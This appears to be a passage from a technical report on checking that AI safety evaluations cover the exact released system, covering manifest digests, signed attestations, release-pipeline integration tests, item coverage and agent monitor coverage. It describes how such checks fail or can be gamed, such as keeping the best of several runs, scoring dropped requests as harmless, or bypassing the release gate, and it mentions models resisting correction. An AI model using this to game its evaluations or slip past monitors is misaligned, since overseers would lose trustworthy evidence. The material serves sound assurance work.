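The evaluation record contains the manifest digest 8f3a61, but the released system's digest is 21be5c, so the record belongs to a different version. The list in the manifest shows that the system prompt was edited. Under the trigger table used earlier, that edit requires rerunning the harmful-requests and oversight evaluations, 1,100 items in all. The biology and cyber records can stay as they are, and a verifier can confirm from the list that the weights they describe are still in use.

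Programs should supply these values, because a digest that an engineer copies into the record by hand shows only which version the engineer believed was running. The serving program should compute the digests as it loads each component, and the evaluation program should request them at the start and end of each run. Each group of servers and each experiment on a small share of users needs its own manifest. If the log of each request also includes the manifest's digest, a routing fault like Anthropic's will appear in the log as answers from the wrong group.

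An evaluation record needs the dated version of the model that answered, because a provider can point the same name at a new model halfway through a run. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for AI coding agents with one field for the model that the software requested and another for the dated version that answered.

The record should also identify the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each verdict to the version of the artifact, the version of the program that judged it, and the environment in which it ran. Under this scheme, a candidate that fails and is corrected becomes a new candidate with a new identity, so it can't inherit the old one's verdict. For a safety evaluation, the record should also include digests of the questions and the scoring program. Otherwise, someone could remove the 50 hardest questions without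 the record showing the change.

A digest changes if any byte changes, so even a harmless edit, such as the header note in the trials described earlier, gives the system a new identity. Digests are also harder to use for inputs that change over time. If the system prompt includes the current date, the developer has to compute the digest of the template instead. The developer can't compute a digest in advance for web pages that the model will look up later.

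Systems with identical manifests can still behave differently. A manifest that included the sampling code would have changed when Anthropic rewrote that code, and the gate could have required new evaluations. Those evaluations might still have missed the fault, because it also depended on how many requests the chips were handling at once, which changes with traffic and isn't in any file. Anthropic's remedy included more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the production systems.

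Abraham and Bucknall point out that Replicate, a hosting company, already labels each deployed model with a digest of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the digest and later request exactly that version, provided Replicate computes and reports its digests correctly.

### Signed statements about an evaluation

So far, anyone who can edit the evaluation record can replace 8f3a61 with 21be5c. An attestation makes such edits detectable. One widely used format comes from in-toto, a framework for recording who did what to a piece of software on its way to users. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, describe its three main parts: a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. For the invented developer's harmful-requests evaluation they might contain the following:

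| Part | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Identifies the thing the statement is about, by digest | The manifest with digest 8f3a61 |
| Predicate type | Identifies the kind of claim, so that software knows which fields to expect | Safety evaluation result, version 1 |
| Predicate | Holds the claim itself | 1,000 of 1,000 items run; 12 harmful answers, limit 20; start and finish times; digests of the questions, scoring program and log |

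The evaluation system then signs the statement by using a private key, a secret number, to compute a signature from the statement's exact bytes. It puts the statement and signature together in a digital envelope. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the two belong together. If someone changes the 12 to a 2, or swaps the subject's digest, the check fails. Sigstore, a popular signing service, makes keys easier to manage by issuing short-lived ones tied to people's existing identities, and it records the signatures in a log.

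Tan and colleagues' March 2026 proposal applies this format to language models and divides the claims into two groups. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, training settings, and hardware used to make the model, along with the times and logs of the run. Release claims cover what a user needs to know before running the model: its identity, its file format, any code packed in with the weights, the results of security scans, a summary of evaluations, and the permissions it needs. Signed statements bind the claims to the digest of the model's files, and a gate checks them before admitting the model. Because the claims refer to exact bytes, nobody can move them to a different file with the same name.

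The training claims would also help when developers test a stand-in, such as a helpful-only variant, in place of the released model. A digest can show that the two models differ, but not that they are related. Signed claims about the code, data and starting weights of both training runs could document how staff made the variant.

The proposal, however, is mainly meant to protect companies that download somebody else's model from malicious code that comes with it, so its evaluation summary covers only "minimal checks" such as sanity and regression tests. None of the release claims covers the system prompt, safety classifiers or routing. To use the scheme for safety evaluations, a developer would have to make the manifest the subject of the claims and add a full result for each required evaluation.

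The proposal is also a four-page position paper with no results. Tan and colleagues plan to try the gate on compromised software packages, malicious model files and models with hidden backdoors, and to measure the delay it adds. They would count an attack step as covered if it triggers at least one of the gate's rules. Even a good result on that measure would give little evidence about whether safety evaluations match released versions.

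### What a signature shows

Kainan and Hershman write that a signature shows only that a signer the verifier already recognizes produced the statement, and that nobody has altered the text since. It doesn't show that the claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact.

A signed statement can be false even if its signature is valid. If the evaluation program connects to the wrong server and takes the digest from a settings file, it will sign a statement that ties the score to a version it never tested. The times in the statement are also unverified unless an independent service stamps them. Anyone with the private key can sign anything, whether that is a thief who copied it or the release team, so the evaluation system should keep the key where people under pressure to release can't reach it.

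Developers should correct honest mistakes without removing the original figures. In September 2025, more than three months after publishing its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic (2025) corrected wrong figures for one of the evaluations and noted the change in the card's changelog. If the results were in a signed statement, the developer would issue a new statement that refers to the original and explains the error. A verifier could then see which figures the company had when it decided to release the model.

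Omission is harder to detect, because a signature protects the text of a statement but can't stop anyone from deleting it. Suppose a candidate model gives harmful answers to 2.5% of requests, and the developer draws 1,000 new requests for each run. The candidate has about a 13% chance of staying below 20 failures in a single run. If the team runs the evaluation five times and keeps only the best result, the chance rises to about 50%. The remaining statement is still genuine, correctly signed and tied to the right version. To make missing runs detectable, the evaluation system can sign a numbered statement when each run starts and another when it ends, and immediately send each one to a log that the team can't edit.

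## Integration tests that show the release process calls the evaluation

Digests and signatures tie an evaluation result to a model version, but they can't make the release software run the evaluation. Developers have to check that it does by testing the release software itself, as they would any other program.

### One evaluation at three levels

Jin and Offutt (1995), in *Integration Testing Based on Software Couplings*, distinguish three levels of software testing. Unit testing runs each piece of a program separately, integration testing runs pieces together as developers assemble them, and system testing, often called end-to-end testing, runs the whole program. For the invented developer's cyber evaluation, the three levels might look like this:

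| Level | What the test does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Gives the scoring program ten stored answers and compares its total with the known one | The scoring program adds up correctly |
| Integration | Runs the release function on a test candidate and checks which evaluations it starts | The release function calls the cyber evaluation on that candidate |
| End-to-end | Enters the command that staff use for a release and looks for a finished record of 200 items | The whole route from command to record works |

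Suppose the cyber evaluation has 60 unit tests that cover scoring, loading questions and handling broken answers. Each test runs the evaluation's code directly, without going through the release function, so all 60 will pass even if the release function never calls the evaluation.

Uncalled code turned up in Jin and Offutt's own trial. They used Mistix, a 533-line program for managing files, into which researchers had put 21 faults for earlier work. Eight of the faults were in functions that Mistix never called, because programmers had written parts of it for reuse and Mistix didn't need everything in them. No test of the assembled program could reach those faults.

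### Searching the code for a path

The easiest check is a static search, which examines the code without running it. The tester starts at the release command, lists every function it calls, then lists what those functions call, and continues until the list includes the evaluation or there are no more calls to follow. Searching the repository for the evaluation's name isn't enough, since the only match might be in a nightly job unrelated to releases.

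Some calls are hard to follow. The *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Handbook* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), written at Boeing for the US Federal Aviation Administration, points out that one component can refer to another indirectly, through an alias or a pointer. The search then has to identify everything the reference could stand for.

Release pipelines add further indirection because separate programs often start one another through settings files and queues. The software company Red Hat's June 2026 guide *Add automated AI evaluations to your CI/CD pipeline* gives an example. A workflow file on GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code, starts the evaluation when somebody proposes an edit to the model folder, the prompts folder or the evaluation's own settings. A search of the application's code would miss this call because it is in the workflow file. The workflow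 checks edits before they are merged into the repository, so a verifier still has to trace how a merged version reaches users. A failed evaluation blocks the merge only if the repository's settings make the check mandatory, and those settings are stored outside the workflow file.

A search can also find a path that never runs. The companion report, *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 2 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), gives the example of a program that checks the same condition twice. A value appears to have four ways to pass from the first check to the second, but only two are possible because the condition doesn't change in between. A release function could have the same flaw if it starts the cyber evaluation only for candidates labelled "new model", but does so inside a branch that handles only system prompt edits. The search would then find a path to the evaluation that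 no candidate can take.

If a thorough search finds no path from the release process to the evaluation, that is strong evidence of a problem. Finding a path is only weak evidence that the evaluation runs, because no general method can determine which paths can run.

### Recording the calls with a spy

The tester has to run the release function to see what it does. For this test, the evaluations can be replaced with a spy, a stand-in that logs each call it receives and then returns a prepared answer. The test then takes about a second and needs no expensive chips.

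The log should show which evaluation the release function asked for, which candidate it passed along, and when. Chilenski and Kurtz use the term sequencing dependency for a requirement that one component run before another. Here, every required evaluation has to come before publication. In pseudocode, a test for a new model could be:

```
REQUIRED = biology, cyber, harmful requests, oversight

test "release calls every required evaluation":
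    candidate = a small test candidate
    expected  = digest(manifest of candidate)
    calls     = empty list
    published = false

    replace evaluate(name, version) with a spy that:
        adds (name, digest(manifest of version)) to calls
        returns an accepted record for that digest

    replace publish(version) with a spy that:
        asserts digest(manifest of version) == expected
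        for each name in REQUIRED:
            asserts (name, expected) is in calls
        sets published = true

    release(candidate)
    assert published
```

The main assertions are inside the stand-in for publication, so the test checks the log at the moment the version would be published. An evaluation that starts later doesn't count, and neither does one that ran on another version, because its digest won't match. The last line is needed because a release function that stopped immediately would otherwise pass the test without reaching the assertions.

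Someone should copy the list of required evaluations from the written policy into the test by hand. If the test instead reads the same settings file as the release function, deleting the oversight evaluation from that file also removes it from the test, which then passes with only three evaluations. The developer also needs a version of the test for each type of change, since an edit to the system prompt, for example, requires only the harmful requests and oversight evaluations.

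This spy returns its result immediately, but a real evaluation may take hours. With Red Hat's tool, the command that starts an evaluation returns immediately unless the engineer adds the `--wait` option. If somebody removes that option, the evaluation still starts before publication, but the release can go ahead before it finishes. A spy for such a tool should therefore report only that the job has started, and the test should control when the result arrives. The stand-in for publication can then check that the evaluations have finished, not just that they were called.

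### Rehearsing a release with a small model

An end-to-end rehearsal uses the real release command, job queue, evaluation programs and record store. Only the model and the destination are replaced, the model with a small dummy and the destination with a server that no user can reach. A dummy with a few million parameters can answer all 1,600 questions quickly on one machine, so the developer can run the rehearsal every night and after every edit to the release software.

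The dummy's answers should be predictable. If it refuses every request, it will give no harmful answers and score zero on biology and cyber. The tester can script its answers to the oversight questions. Afterwards, the tester looks for four records containing 1,600 item results in total. Each record must contain the dummy's digest and an acceptance time earlier than publication. Changing one byte of the dummy before each rehearsal prevents anyone from mistaking an old record for a new one.

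Testing with a small dummy model won't catch problems that depend on size. In Red Hat's example, the evaluation has an hour to finish, which is plenty for a dummy model but may be too little for a large model answering long questions. Large models also run across many chips and load from many files, and either step can fail in ways that a dummy model never triggers.

### Deleting the call

The simplest way to check these tests is to break the release software and see which fail. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical developer makes each of the following changes, one at a time. The static search looks only for a path from the normal release command to the evaluation, and the spy test is the one in the pseudocode.

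| Change to the release software | 60 unit tests | Static search | Spy test | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the call to the cyber evaluation | Pass | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keep the call, but give it the previous version | Pass | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Move the call to after publication | Pass | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Stop waiting for the cyber result | Pass | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless the dummy finishes first |
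| Add an emergency script that copies weights straight to the servers | Pass | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The unit tests pass in every row, even the first, where the release process no longer includes the cyber evaluation. An engineer who relied on them would see 60 green ticks. The rehearsal may miss the problem in the fourth row because a dummy can answer so quickly that its result arrives before publication anyway. Adding a delay to the evaluation would fix this.

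In the last row, every test passes because the tests all start from the normal release command, which the emergency script doesn't use. To catch such a route, the developer can repeat the search and the rehearsal from each route on the list described earlier. The developer can also restrict access so that only the release gate can write to the servers, which would make the emergency script fail.

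### What stand-ins hide

A spy returns whatever its author expects the real component to return. Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* describes tools that take one function out of a program and generate stand-ins for everything around it. Romanski, whose company tests aircraft software, considers this fine for testing the function but says it "leaves a big verification hole" in testing the connections between components.

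Differences in units are one example. Chilenski and Kurtz recommend checking that a value means the same thing on both sides of a connection, such as an altitude in feet above sea level. Suppose the invented developer's gate stores its limit for harmful requests as 2, meaning 2%, but the evaluation reports its result as a fraction. A candidate that gives 25 harmful answers out of 1,000 should fail, but the gate compares 0.025 with 2 and accepts it. The spy test passes because whoever wrote the spy assumed percentages and made it return 1.2. The rehearsal also passes, because a dummy that always refuses scores zero in either unit. A dummy scripted to give 25 harmful answers would reveal the mistake.

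Red Hat's guide contains a different kind of fault, which a spy would hide. After the evaluation, the GitHub workflow saves the results under the identifier of the edit that started it. To find those results, it gets a list of completed jobs from the past hour from the evaluation service and takes the first one. This step runs even if the evaluation failed, so it could save another run's scores under this edit's identifier. A second script in the guide avoids the problem by keeping the job number it receives when it submits the evaluation. A test that replaced the evaluation service with a spy would probably return only one job, so both methods would appear to work.

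Running the same few checks against both the spy and the real service every night will show when their responses no longer match. The checks could submit a small evaluation, request its result, and compare the names, units and format in the two responses.

Rehearsals also become less realistic over time. Staff fix a production setting during an outage and forget to copy the fix, or cut the rehearsal to ten questions per evaluation to save money. Other differences from production exist from the start. Red Hat's tool keeps separate profiles for staging (the rehearsal environment) and production, each with its own server address, password and time limit. An option in the command overrides an environment variable, which overrides the profile, so the settings file alone doesn't show which values a run used. The evaluation's pass marks can also be stored outside the repository, in a shared collection.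 The pipeline picks up changes to these marks automatically, which Red Hat presents as a convenience, so two runs from identical files can apply different pass marks.

A developer can limit this drift by using one settings file for both environments, with a short list of permitted differences such as addresses and passwords. Each run should record the settings it used, and a nightly program can compare the two environments and report any difference that isn't on the list. The developer still needs the harmless trial changes on production routes described earlier.

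### Measuring coverage of the connections

A developer still has to decide how many integration tests are enough. Jin and Offutt proposed counting the connections between components and measuring the percentage that the tests exercise. They refined the method in 1998, and Alexander and Offutt's *Coupling-based Testing of O-O Programs* restates its four criteria, which trace a value from where one component sets it to where another uses it.

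Suppose the release function gets a candidate's digest in one of two ways. In an ordinary release it computes the digest from the manifest, and after a crash it reads the digest from a saved file. The evaluation also has two ways of using the digest, either to load the model onto a fresh server or to find a server that is already running it. The criteria then require the following:

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Fewest tests here |
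|---|---|---|
| Call coupling | Run every call from one component to another | 1 |
| All-coupling-defs | Take the value from each place that sets it to at least one place that uses it | 2 |
| All-coupling-uses | Take the value from each place that sets it to every place that uses it | 4 |
| All-coupling-paths | Also cover the different sets of steps in between, so that each loop runs at least once | 4 or more |

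Tests that meet the stricter criteria find faults that depend on a combination of conditions. For example, the saved file might keep only the first eight characters of the digest. A fresh server can find the right model from those eight characters, but the program that looks for a running server needs an exact match and, if it finds none, uses whatever model is already loaded. Only a release that resumes after a crash and then uses a running server would evaluate the wrong version. Two tests could satisfy all-coupling-defs without trying that combination, but all-coupling-uses requires it.

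Jin and Offutt's 1995 trial gives some evidence that this approach works. Integration testing could detect 12 of the 21 faults in Mistix. Coupling-based testing found 11 of them with 37 test cases, while a method based on the program's specification found 7 with 72. The specification-based tests found the one fault that the coupling-based tests missed. The trial was small, as Jin and Offutt acknowledge. It used one short program with faults that researchers had chosen by intuition, and Jin wrote the coupling-based tests by hand.

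DO-178B, a 1992 standard for aircraft software, has a similar requirement. At its three most demanding levels, developers must confirm the data coupling and control coupling between components. Data coupling means that one component depends on data from another, and control coupling means that one component influences how another runs. The standard sets measurable targets for the statements and decisions that tests must exercise, but none for coupling. As a target for coupling, Chilenski and Kurtz recommended covering every call between components and every feasible pair of places where one component sets a value and another uses it.

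The successor standard, DO-178C, more explicitly requires analysis to confirm that testing "has exercised" the coupling, as quoted in LDRA's *Understanding and Measuring Data Coupling & Control Coupling*. Rapita Systems' *Discover Data Coupling & Control Coupling* says that at the two most demanding levels, the developer must meet this objective "with independence", which in practice means someone other than the code's author checks it. AI developers could adopt that rule for release software with little extra work.

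However, these measures don't detect a missing evaluation call if the tester counts only the calls in the code. When the invented developer's release function contains four evaluation calls and the tests run all four, call coverage is 100%. If someone deletes the cyber call, the tests run all three remaining calls, and coverage is still 100%. Chilenski and Kurtz warn that code coverage will generally not detect that a required function is missing from the code.

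Their procedure for sequencing deals with this by starting from the design documents. The verifier lists the calls the design requires and the calls in the code, then compares the two lists. Tests must then execute each call, and someone must justify in writing any call the tests omit. After the deletion, coverage is 75% because only three of the four evaluations on the policy's list are called, and the missing call is obvious.

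### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Tests that check components but not the connection between them can miss serious faults, as they did at the security company CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports serious disruption at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that it updates the sensor between software releases by sending small files of detection rules. Each field in a rule contains either a specific pattern to look for or a wildcard that matches anything. Before the company sends the files, a program called the Content Validator checks them against a written definition of the rules. On the customer's computer, the Content Interpreter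 compares the rules with what is happening in Windows.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule. The definition gave it 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. A separate stress test, which used a rule that matched anything, also passed. CrowdStrike then sent customers several rules of this type, again with wildcards in the last field, and they caused no trouble.

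One of the two rules CrowdStrike sent on 19 July had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The validator approved it because the definition specified 21 values. When the interpreter tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. The company had tested this type of rule with an initial example, but its procedures didn't require testing each new rule in the interpreter before release.

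The tests had run the interpreter many times, so a measure that counted only calls would have missed the problem. All-coupling-uses would probably have exposed the fault, because it traces each value from where one component sets it to where another uses it. Anyone writing a test for the 21st value would have found that nothing supplied it.

The case also resembles AI releases that change only a prompt or a classifier. CrowdStrike describes its rules as configuration data, "not code". Each new version of the sensor went through extensive tests for Microsoft's certification programme, with the rule files current at the time. CrowdStrike could then send new rules to a certified sensor, just as an AI developer can give a new system prompt to a model it has already evaluated.

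From 25 July, CrowdStrike's interpreter checked the length of the list before reading from it. Two days later, the build software began comparing the number of values the sensor supplied with the number in the definition, and it found no other type of rule with the same mismatch. CrowdStrike also added automated tests that put a specific pattern in every field of every existing type of rule, and made such tests mandatory for future types. It began testing every new rule before release and sending it to successively larger groups of computers, pausing at each stage to look for problems.

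For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the new field tests is to give each setting in the release software an unusual value and confirm that the evaluation receives it. If every rehearsal uses a blank system prompt, for instance, the rehearsals would still pass even if the release software dropped the prompt before evaluation.

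## Measuring how much of the evaluation was executed

A release process can start an evaluation on the right candidate and still get a score from only part of the evaluation. For example, the run may crash, lose its connection to the model or load only half the questions. A verifier can check for this by comparing what ran with what should have run. The share that ran is the execution coverage, and it can differ greatly depending on whether the verifier counts lines of code or test items.

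### Statement, branch and call coverage

Software engineers usually measure coverage in code. Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that ran at least once during a test. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes, such as the yes and no sides of an `if`, that occurred at least once. Call coverage, used in the previous section, is the share of calls between components that ran at least once.

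To get these figures, a coverage tool instruments the program by adding small recording instructions next to the statements and on the branches. When the program reaches one of these instructions, it marks that place in a table. After the run, the tool divides the number of marked places by the total.

Reduced to its essentials, the program for the harmful-requests evaluation might be:

```
for each question in the file:
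    answer = ask(model, question)
    if answer is empty:
        result = "harmless"
    else:
        result = grade(answer)
    save(question, result)
```

It has six executable statements, one `if` with two branches, and calls to three other components (`ask`, `grade` and `save`). Its coverage rises very quickly:

| Questions in the file | Statements | Branches of the `if` | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
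| 1, with a normal answer | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| 2, one of them with an empty answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000, one of them with an empty answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two questions are enough for full coverage on all three measures because coverage tracks only the code, and the program reads the questions from a data file. Cutting that file from 1,000 questions to two leaves coverage unchanged. Some tools also count how often each line ran, which would reveal the cut but not which questions the model received or whether it answered them.

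Low code coverage is more informative. If the line containing `grade` never ran, the program graded nothing, whatever score it reports.

### What high code coverage predicts

Even for ordinary software, researchers disagree about how much high coverage shows about how well tests catch faults. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five large Java programs, the biggest with about 724,000 lines. From each program's own tests, they drew 1,000 random sets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 and so on), for 31,000 sets in all. They measured each set's coverage, then counted how many faults it caught among thousands that a tool had introduced by making small changes to the code (mutation testing).

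The study used Kendall's tau to compare coverage with the number of faults caught. Tau is 1 when both rank the test sets in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Across sets of all sizes, tau was high, from 0.79 to 0.95, but partly because larger sets cover more code and catch more faults. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, tau fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Measuring branch coverage added little predictive value beyond statement coverage.

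Tests can run code without checking it thoroughly. In HSQLDB, a database, test sets with higher coverage caught a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran, because they included tests that ran a lot of code but caught few of its faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal inadequate tests, but that high coverage doesn't show that tests are effective and makes a poor target. One weakness of their method is that they assumed any introduced fault missed by a program's full set of tests made no difference to its behaviour, which excluded up to 35% of the faults. Another is that few of their test sets reached very high coverage.

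Later replies defended coverage. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a blog post by a mutation testing researcher, stressed that the study itself had found a strong relationship before controlling for size. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (2020), by Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, is the fullest reply. It cites a 2014 study of 250 Java projects in which statement coverage strongly predicted how many faults the tests caught, and including the number of tests did not improve the prediction.

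Chen and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't hold the number of tests fixed. Developers write tests for a new feature or a bug, rather than picking them at random until they have 100. Coverage and size therefore grow together, and fixing one necessarily weakens the other's relationship with faults caught. They also show that if 90% of test sets catch a particular fault, the correlation between coverage and catching it can't exceed about 0.58, however good a guide coverage is. The first objection is convincing, and it suggests that Inozemtseva and Holmes's results understate the value of coverage in normal development. The second applies less directly to their study, which measured the share of many faults that each set caught. Neither paper treats full coverage as proof that a set of tests is good.

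### Item coverage

For a safety evaluation, it makes more sense to count test items:

item coverage = items completed and validly scored ÷ items required

A valid score is based on an answer the model actually gave. The developer's written policy should set the number of items required, because otherwise a run that loaded only two questions could count as 100% complete. The verifier should also count distinct items, so that running one question twice doesn't make up for another that never ran.

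A target of 100% makes more sense for evaluations than for code. Developers can raise code coverage with tests that check very little, but the policy fixes an evaluation's items in advance, so the only ways to reach 100% are to run every item or to loosen the rule for what counts as a valid score.

Developers should report item coverage separately for each evaluation. Suppose the invented developer completes 1,520 of its 1,600 items, and all 80 missing items belong to the oversight evaluation:

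| Evaluation | Required | Validly scored | Item coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Cyber | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Acceptance of oversight | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All four together | 1,600 | 1,520 | 95% |

The total hides the problem because the oversight evaluation is so small. Had it never started, the total would still be 94%.

Running 20 items also provides much weaker evidence than running 100. If the model accepts correction in all 20, it might still resist in as many as 14% of such situations, at the 95% confidence level. If it accepts correction in all 100, that upper limit falls to 3%. The 14% figure also assumes that the missing items resemble the ones that ran, but items often go missing for a shared reason. For example, the 80 missing items might be the ones in which the model can use tools, because the isolated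 computer they run on failed to start.

Breaking coverage down by type of item is therefore also useful. Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can already break scores down this way. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes a function that groups items by a label, such as category, and calculates a result for each group. A developer could use the same labels to calculate coverage for each group.

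### Errors that count as safe answers

The accuracy of item coverage depends on the rule for recognizing invalid answers. Suppose another developer's policy blocks a release if the model gives harmful answers to more than 8% of 1,000 harmful requests. During the run, the connection to the model fails for 400 requests. The evaluation program replaces each missing answer with empty text and, like the program above, marks it harmless. The model gives harmful answers to 60 of the other 600 requests.

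| How the developer treats the 400 errors | Calculation | Harmful answers | Against the 8% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as harmless | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% | Passes |
| Leaves them out | 60 ÷ 600 | 10% | Fails |

Item coverage is 60%. The rate of harmful answers across all 1,000 requests could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 400 lost requests would have got a harmful answer, to 46%, if all of them would have. The model would exceed the limit if 21 of those 400 got harmful answers. That is about 5%, or half the rate among the requests that went through, so the model would very probably have failed a complete run.

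Errors can also make a dangerous ability look smaller. A score above 60% on the invented developer's biology evaluation calls for stronger safeguards. Suppose the model gets 170 of the 300 questions right and 30 end in errors. It scores 63% on the questions it answered, but 57% if the program counts the errors as wrong answers. Counting errors as wrong is cautious when a developer wants to show how capable its model is, but lenient when it wants to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

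Makers of evaluation software know about this problem. LatticeFlow's *Python Scorers* advises users to report an error when a request times out, because a timeout provides no information about the model and recording a zero "would quietly bias the metric downwards". LatticeFlow's software lists failed items separately. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator automatically sorts failures into categories, including one for infrastructure errors.

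### Tests that pass without testing anything

In the worst case, item coverage is zero and the evaluation still passes. Suppose the developer's final check on the harmful-requests evaluation is:

```
for each result in results:
    assert result is "harmless"
```

If `results` is empty, the program never reaches the assertion and the test passes, which is called a vacuous pass. Similarly, a check for missed evaluations always passes if the developer requires none.

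Software researchers call a test like this a rotten green test, because testing tools usually show a pass in green. *Rotten Green Tests A First Analysis* says such tests pass "because they assert nothing at all". They can detect a crash but not a wrong result.

Rotten green tests, which pass without running some of their assertions, aren't rare, even in well-established software. Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues (2019), in *Rotten Green Tests*, checked 19,905 tests from mature projects written in the language Pharo, and their tool flagged 294 (about 1.5%). Some had gone unnoticed for at least five years. The tool finds assertions that never ran by inspecting each test's code and recording what executes. It raises some false alarms, for example when a test uses an assertion only under certain conditions. *RTj* (2019) reports 427 rotten tests in 26 open-source Java projects. Aranega, Delplanque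 and colleagues (2021), in *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python*, also found them in Python projects, along with real bugs in Pharo and Python code that rotten tests had hidden.

*Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) traces the problem to the assumption, common in testing software, that a test has passed if it hasn't reported a failure. The paper adds a check for rotten assertions to Google Test, a popular tool for testing C++ programs. The check found 183 in the tests for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and one in Google Test's own tests.

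A test runner, the program that finds and starts tests, can make the same mistake on a larger scale. If it looks in the wrong folder, it may find no tests and report no failures. Python's built-in test runner treated such a run as a success until version 3.12, released in 2023.

For AI evaluations, the equivalent is a score calculated from no items. UK AISI's guide to metrics includes an example that calculates a pass rate and returns 0.0 if there are no scores, which is cautious because zero is the worst pass rate. If a team copied the example to calculate the rate of harmful answers, an empty run would get the best possible score. Another Inspect function in the same guide returns "not a number" when there is nothing to average, which is much safer. UK AISI has also changed Inspect so that a cut-off log that appears empty now causes an error.

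A simple defence is to count the results before looking at them. In the example above, the program should first assert that it has 1,000 results with 1,000 different identifiers. Code coverage also helps if the developer measures it on the final check itself, because it would show that the assertion never ran.

### How Inspect handles errors and partial runs

Inspect records most of what a verifier needs to calculate item coverage, but some of its settings let a run with low coverage finish normally. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an item can end in one of three main ways. The scorer can reach a verdict, hit an error, or finish without a verdict, for instance because a model acting as the grader gave an unreadable reply. Inspect counts verdicts towards the score and leaves out the other two outcomes.

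UK AISI gives an example of four items with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error and one unreadable grade. Inspect calculates an accuracy of 0.5 from the first two items. Item coverage also happens to be 50%, but Inspect doesn't print that figure. The log counts two scored items and one unscored item, and the error is recorded separately in the entry for the item that failed.

These totals can miss scoring failures. If a scorer returns nothing, the count of unscored items doesn't include that item. If a developer runs an item twice and gets one correct answer and one unreadable grade, Inspect by default averages only the readable grades and counts the item as scored.

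By default, Inspect stops a run at the first error. This would have exposed the 400 failed connections if the evaluation program had reported them as errors. If the program had passed on empty text instead, the run would have continued. Inspect's text-matching scorers mark an empty answer as incorrect, with the reason "no_response", and UK AISI notes that such answers count as zero in the default scores.

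Users can change much of this behaviour. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* and UK AISI's *inspect eval-set* describe these settings, among others:

| Setting | What it does | What it could mean for the harmful-requests evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| `fail_on_error=0.1` | Accepts errors in up to 10% of items | 100 of the 1,000 requests can go missing |
| `fail_on_error=False` | Accepts any number of errors | All 1,000 can go missing |
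| `retry_on_error` | Runs an item again after an error | Requests that trigger a bug get extra attempts |
| `score_on_error` | Scores whatever the model had produced before the error | A half-finished answer can count as harmless |
| `--limit 10` | Runs only ten items | The log looks complete unless the verifier knows that the policy requires 1,000 |
| `--no-log-samples` | Leaves individual items out of the log | Nobody can recount the results |

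These settings have legitimate uses. Engineers want a quick run of ten items while they write a new evaluation, and a crash can be a meaningful failure for a model that is supposed to complete a task. UK AISI suggests tolerating errors during development but allowing none in production. A run that supports a release should count as production. UK AISI also warns that retries can distort results and advises users to check whether retried items score differently from the rest.

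Evaluators need to decide separately how to handle refusals. When a provider's content filter stops an answer, Inspect by default scores whatever the model has produced and doesn't treat the refusal as an error. That is reasonable for a test of the served system's safeguards, but not for a test of biological knowledge, where a refusal can be mistaken for ignorance. The `fail_on_refusal` option turns these cases into errors.

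A run can also end with the status "success" even though some items have no valid score. If the program crashes, its log keeps the status "started". Staff can recover the log and either run the unfinished items again, which is the default, or mark them as errors. If they mark them as errors and every expected item then has a final outcome, Inspect can change the status to "success". UK AISI offers this option because some items hang every time, and retrying them could go on forever. Staff can also limit how many unfinished items can be marked as errors.

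UK AISI's *Running Evals* describes separate features that can end a task early based on previous scores, or split its items among several machines and merge the logs afterwards. For these reasons, a verifier should ignore the status line and calculate coverage from the entries for individual items.

### Monitor coverage in tests of AI agents

Some safety evaluations give the model tools and a task that takes many steps, such as processing payments. A monitor, often a second AI model, scores each step for how suspicious it looks. A task can then be complete even though the monitor scored only some of its steps.

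*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes that the log contain a numerical score from a named monitor for every step in which the model used a risky tool. Under this rule, a run can't support a release if any of these steps lacks a score. Monitor coverage is the share of these steps that have scores. The developer decides which tools count as risky, and by default all of them do.

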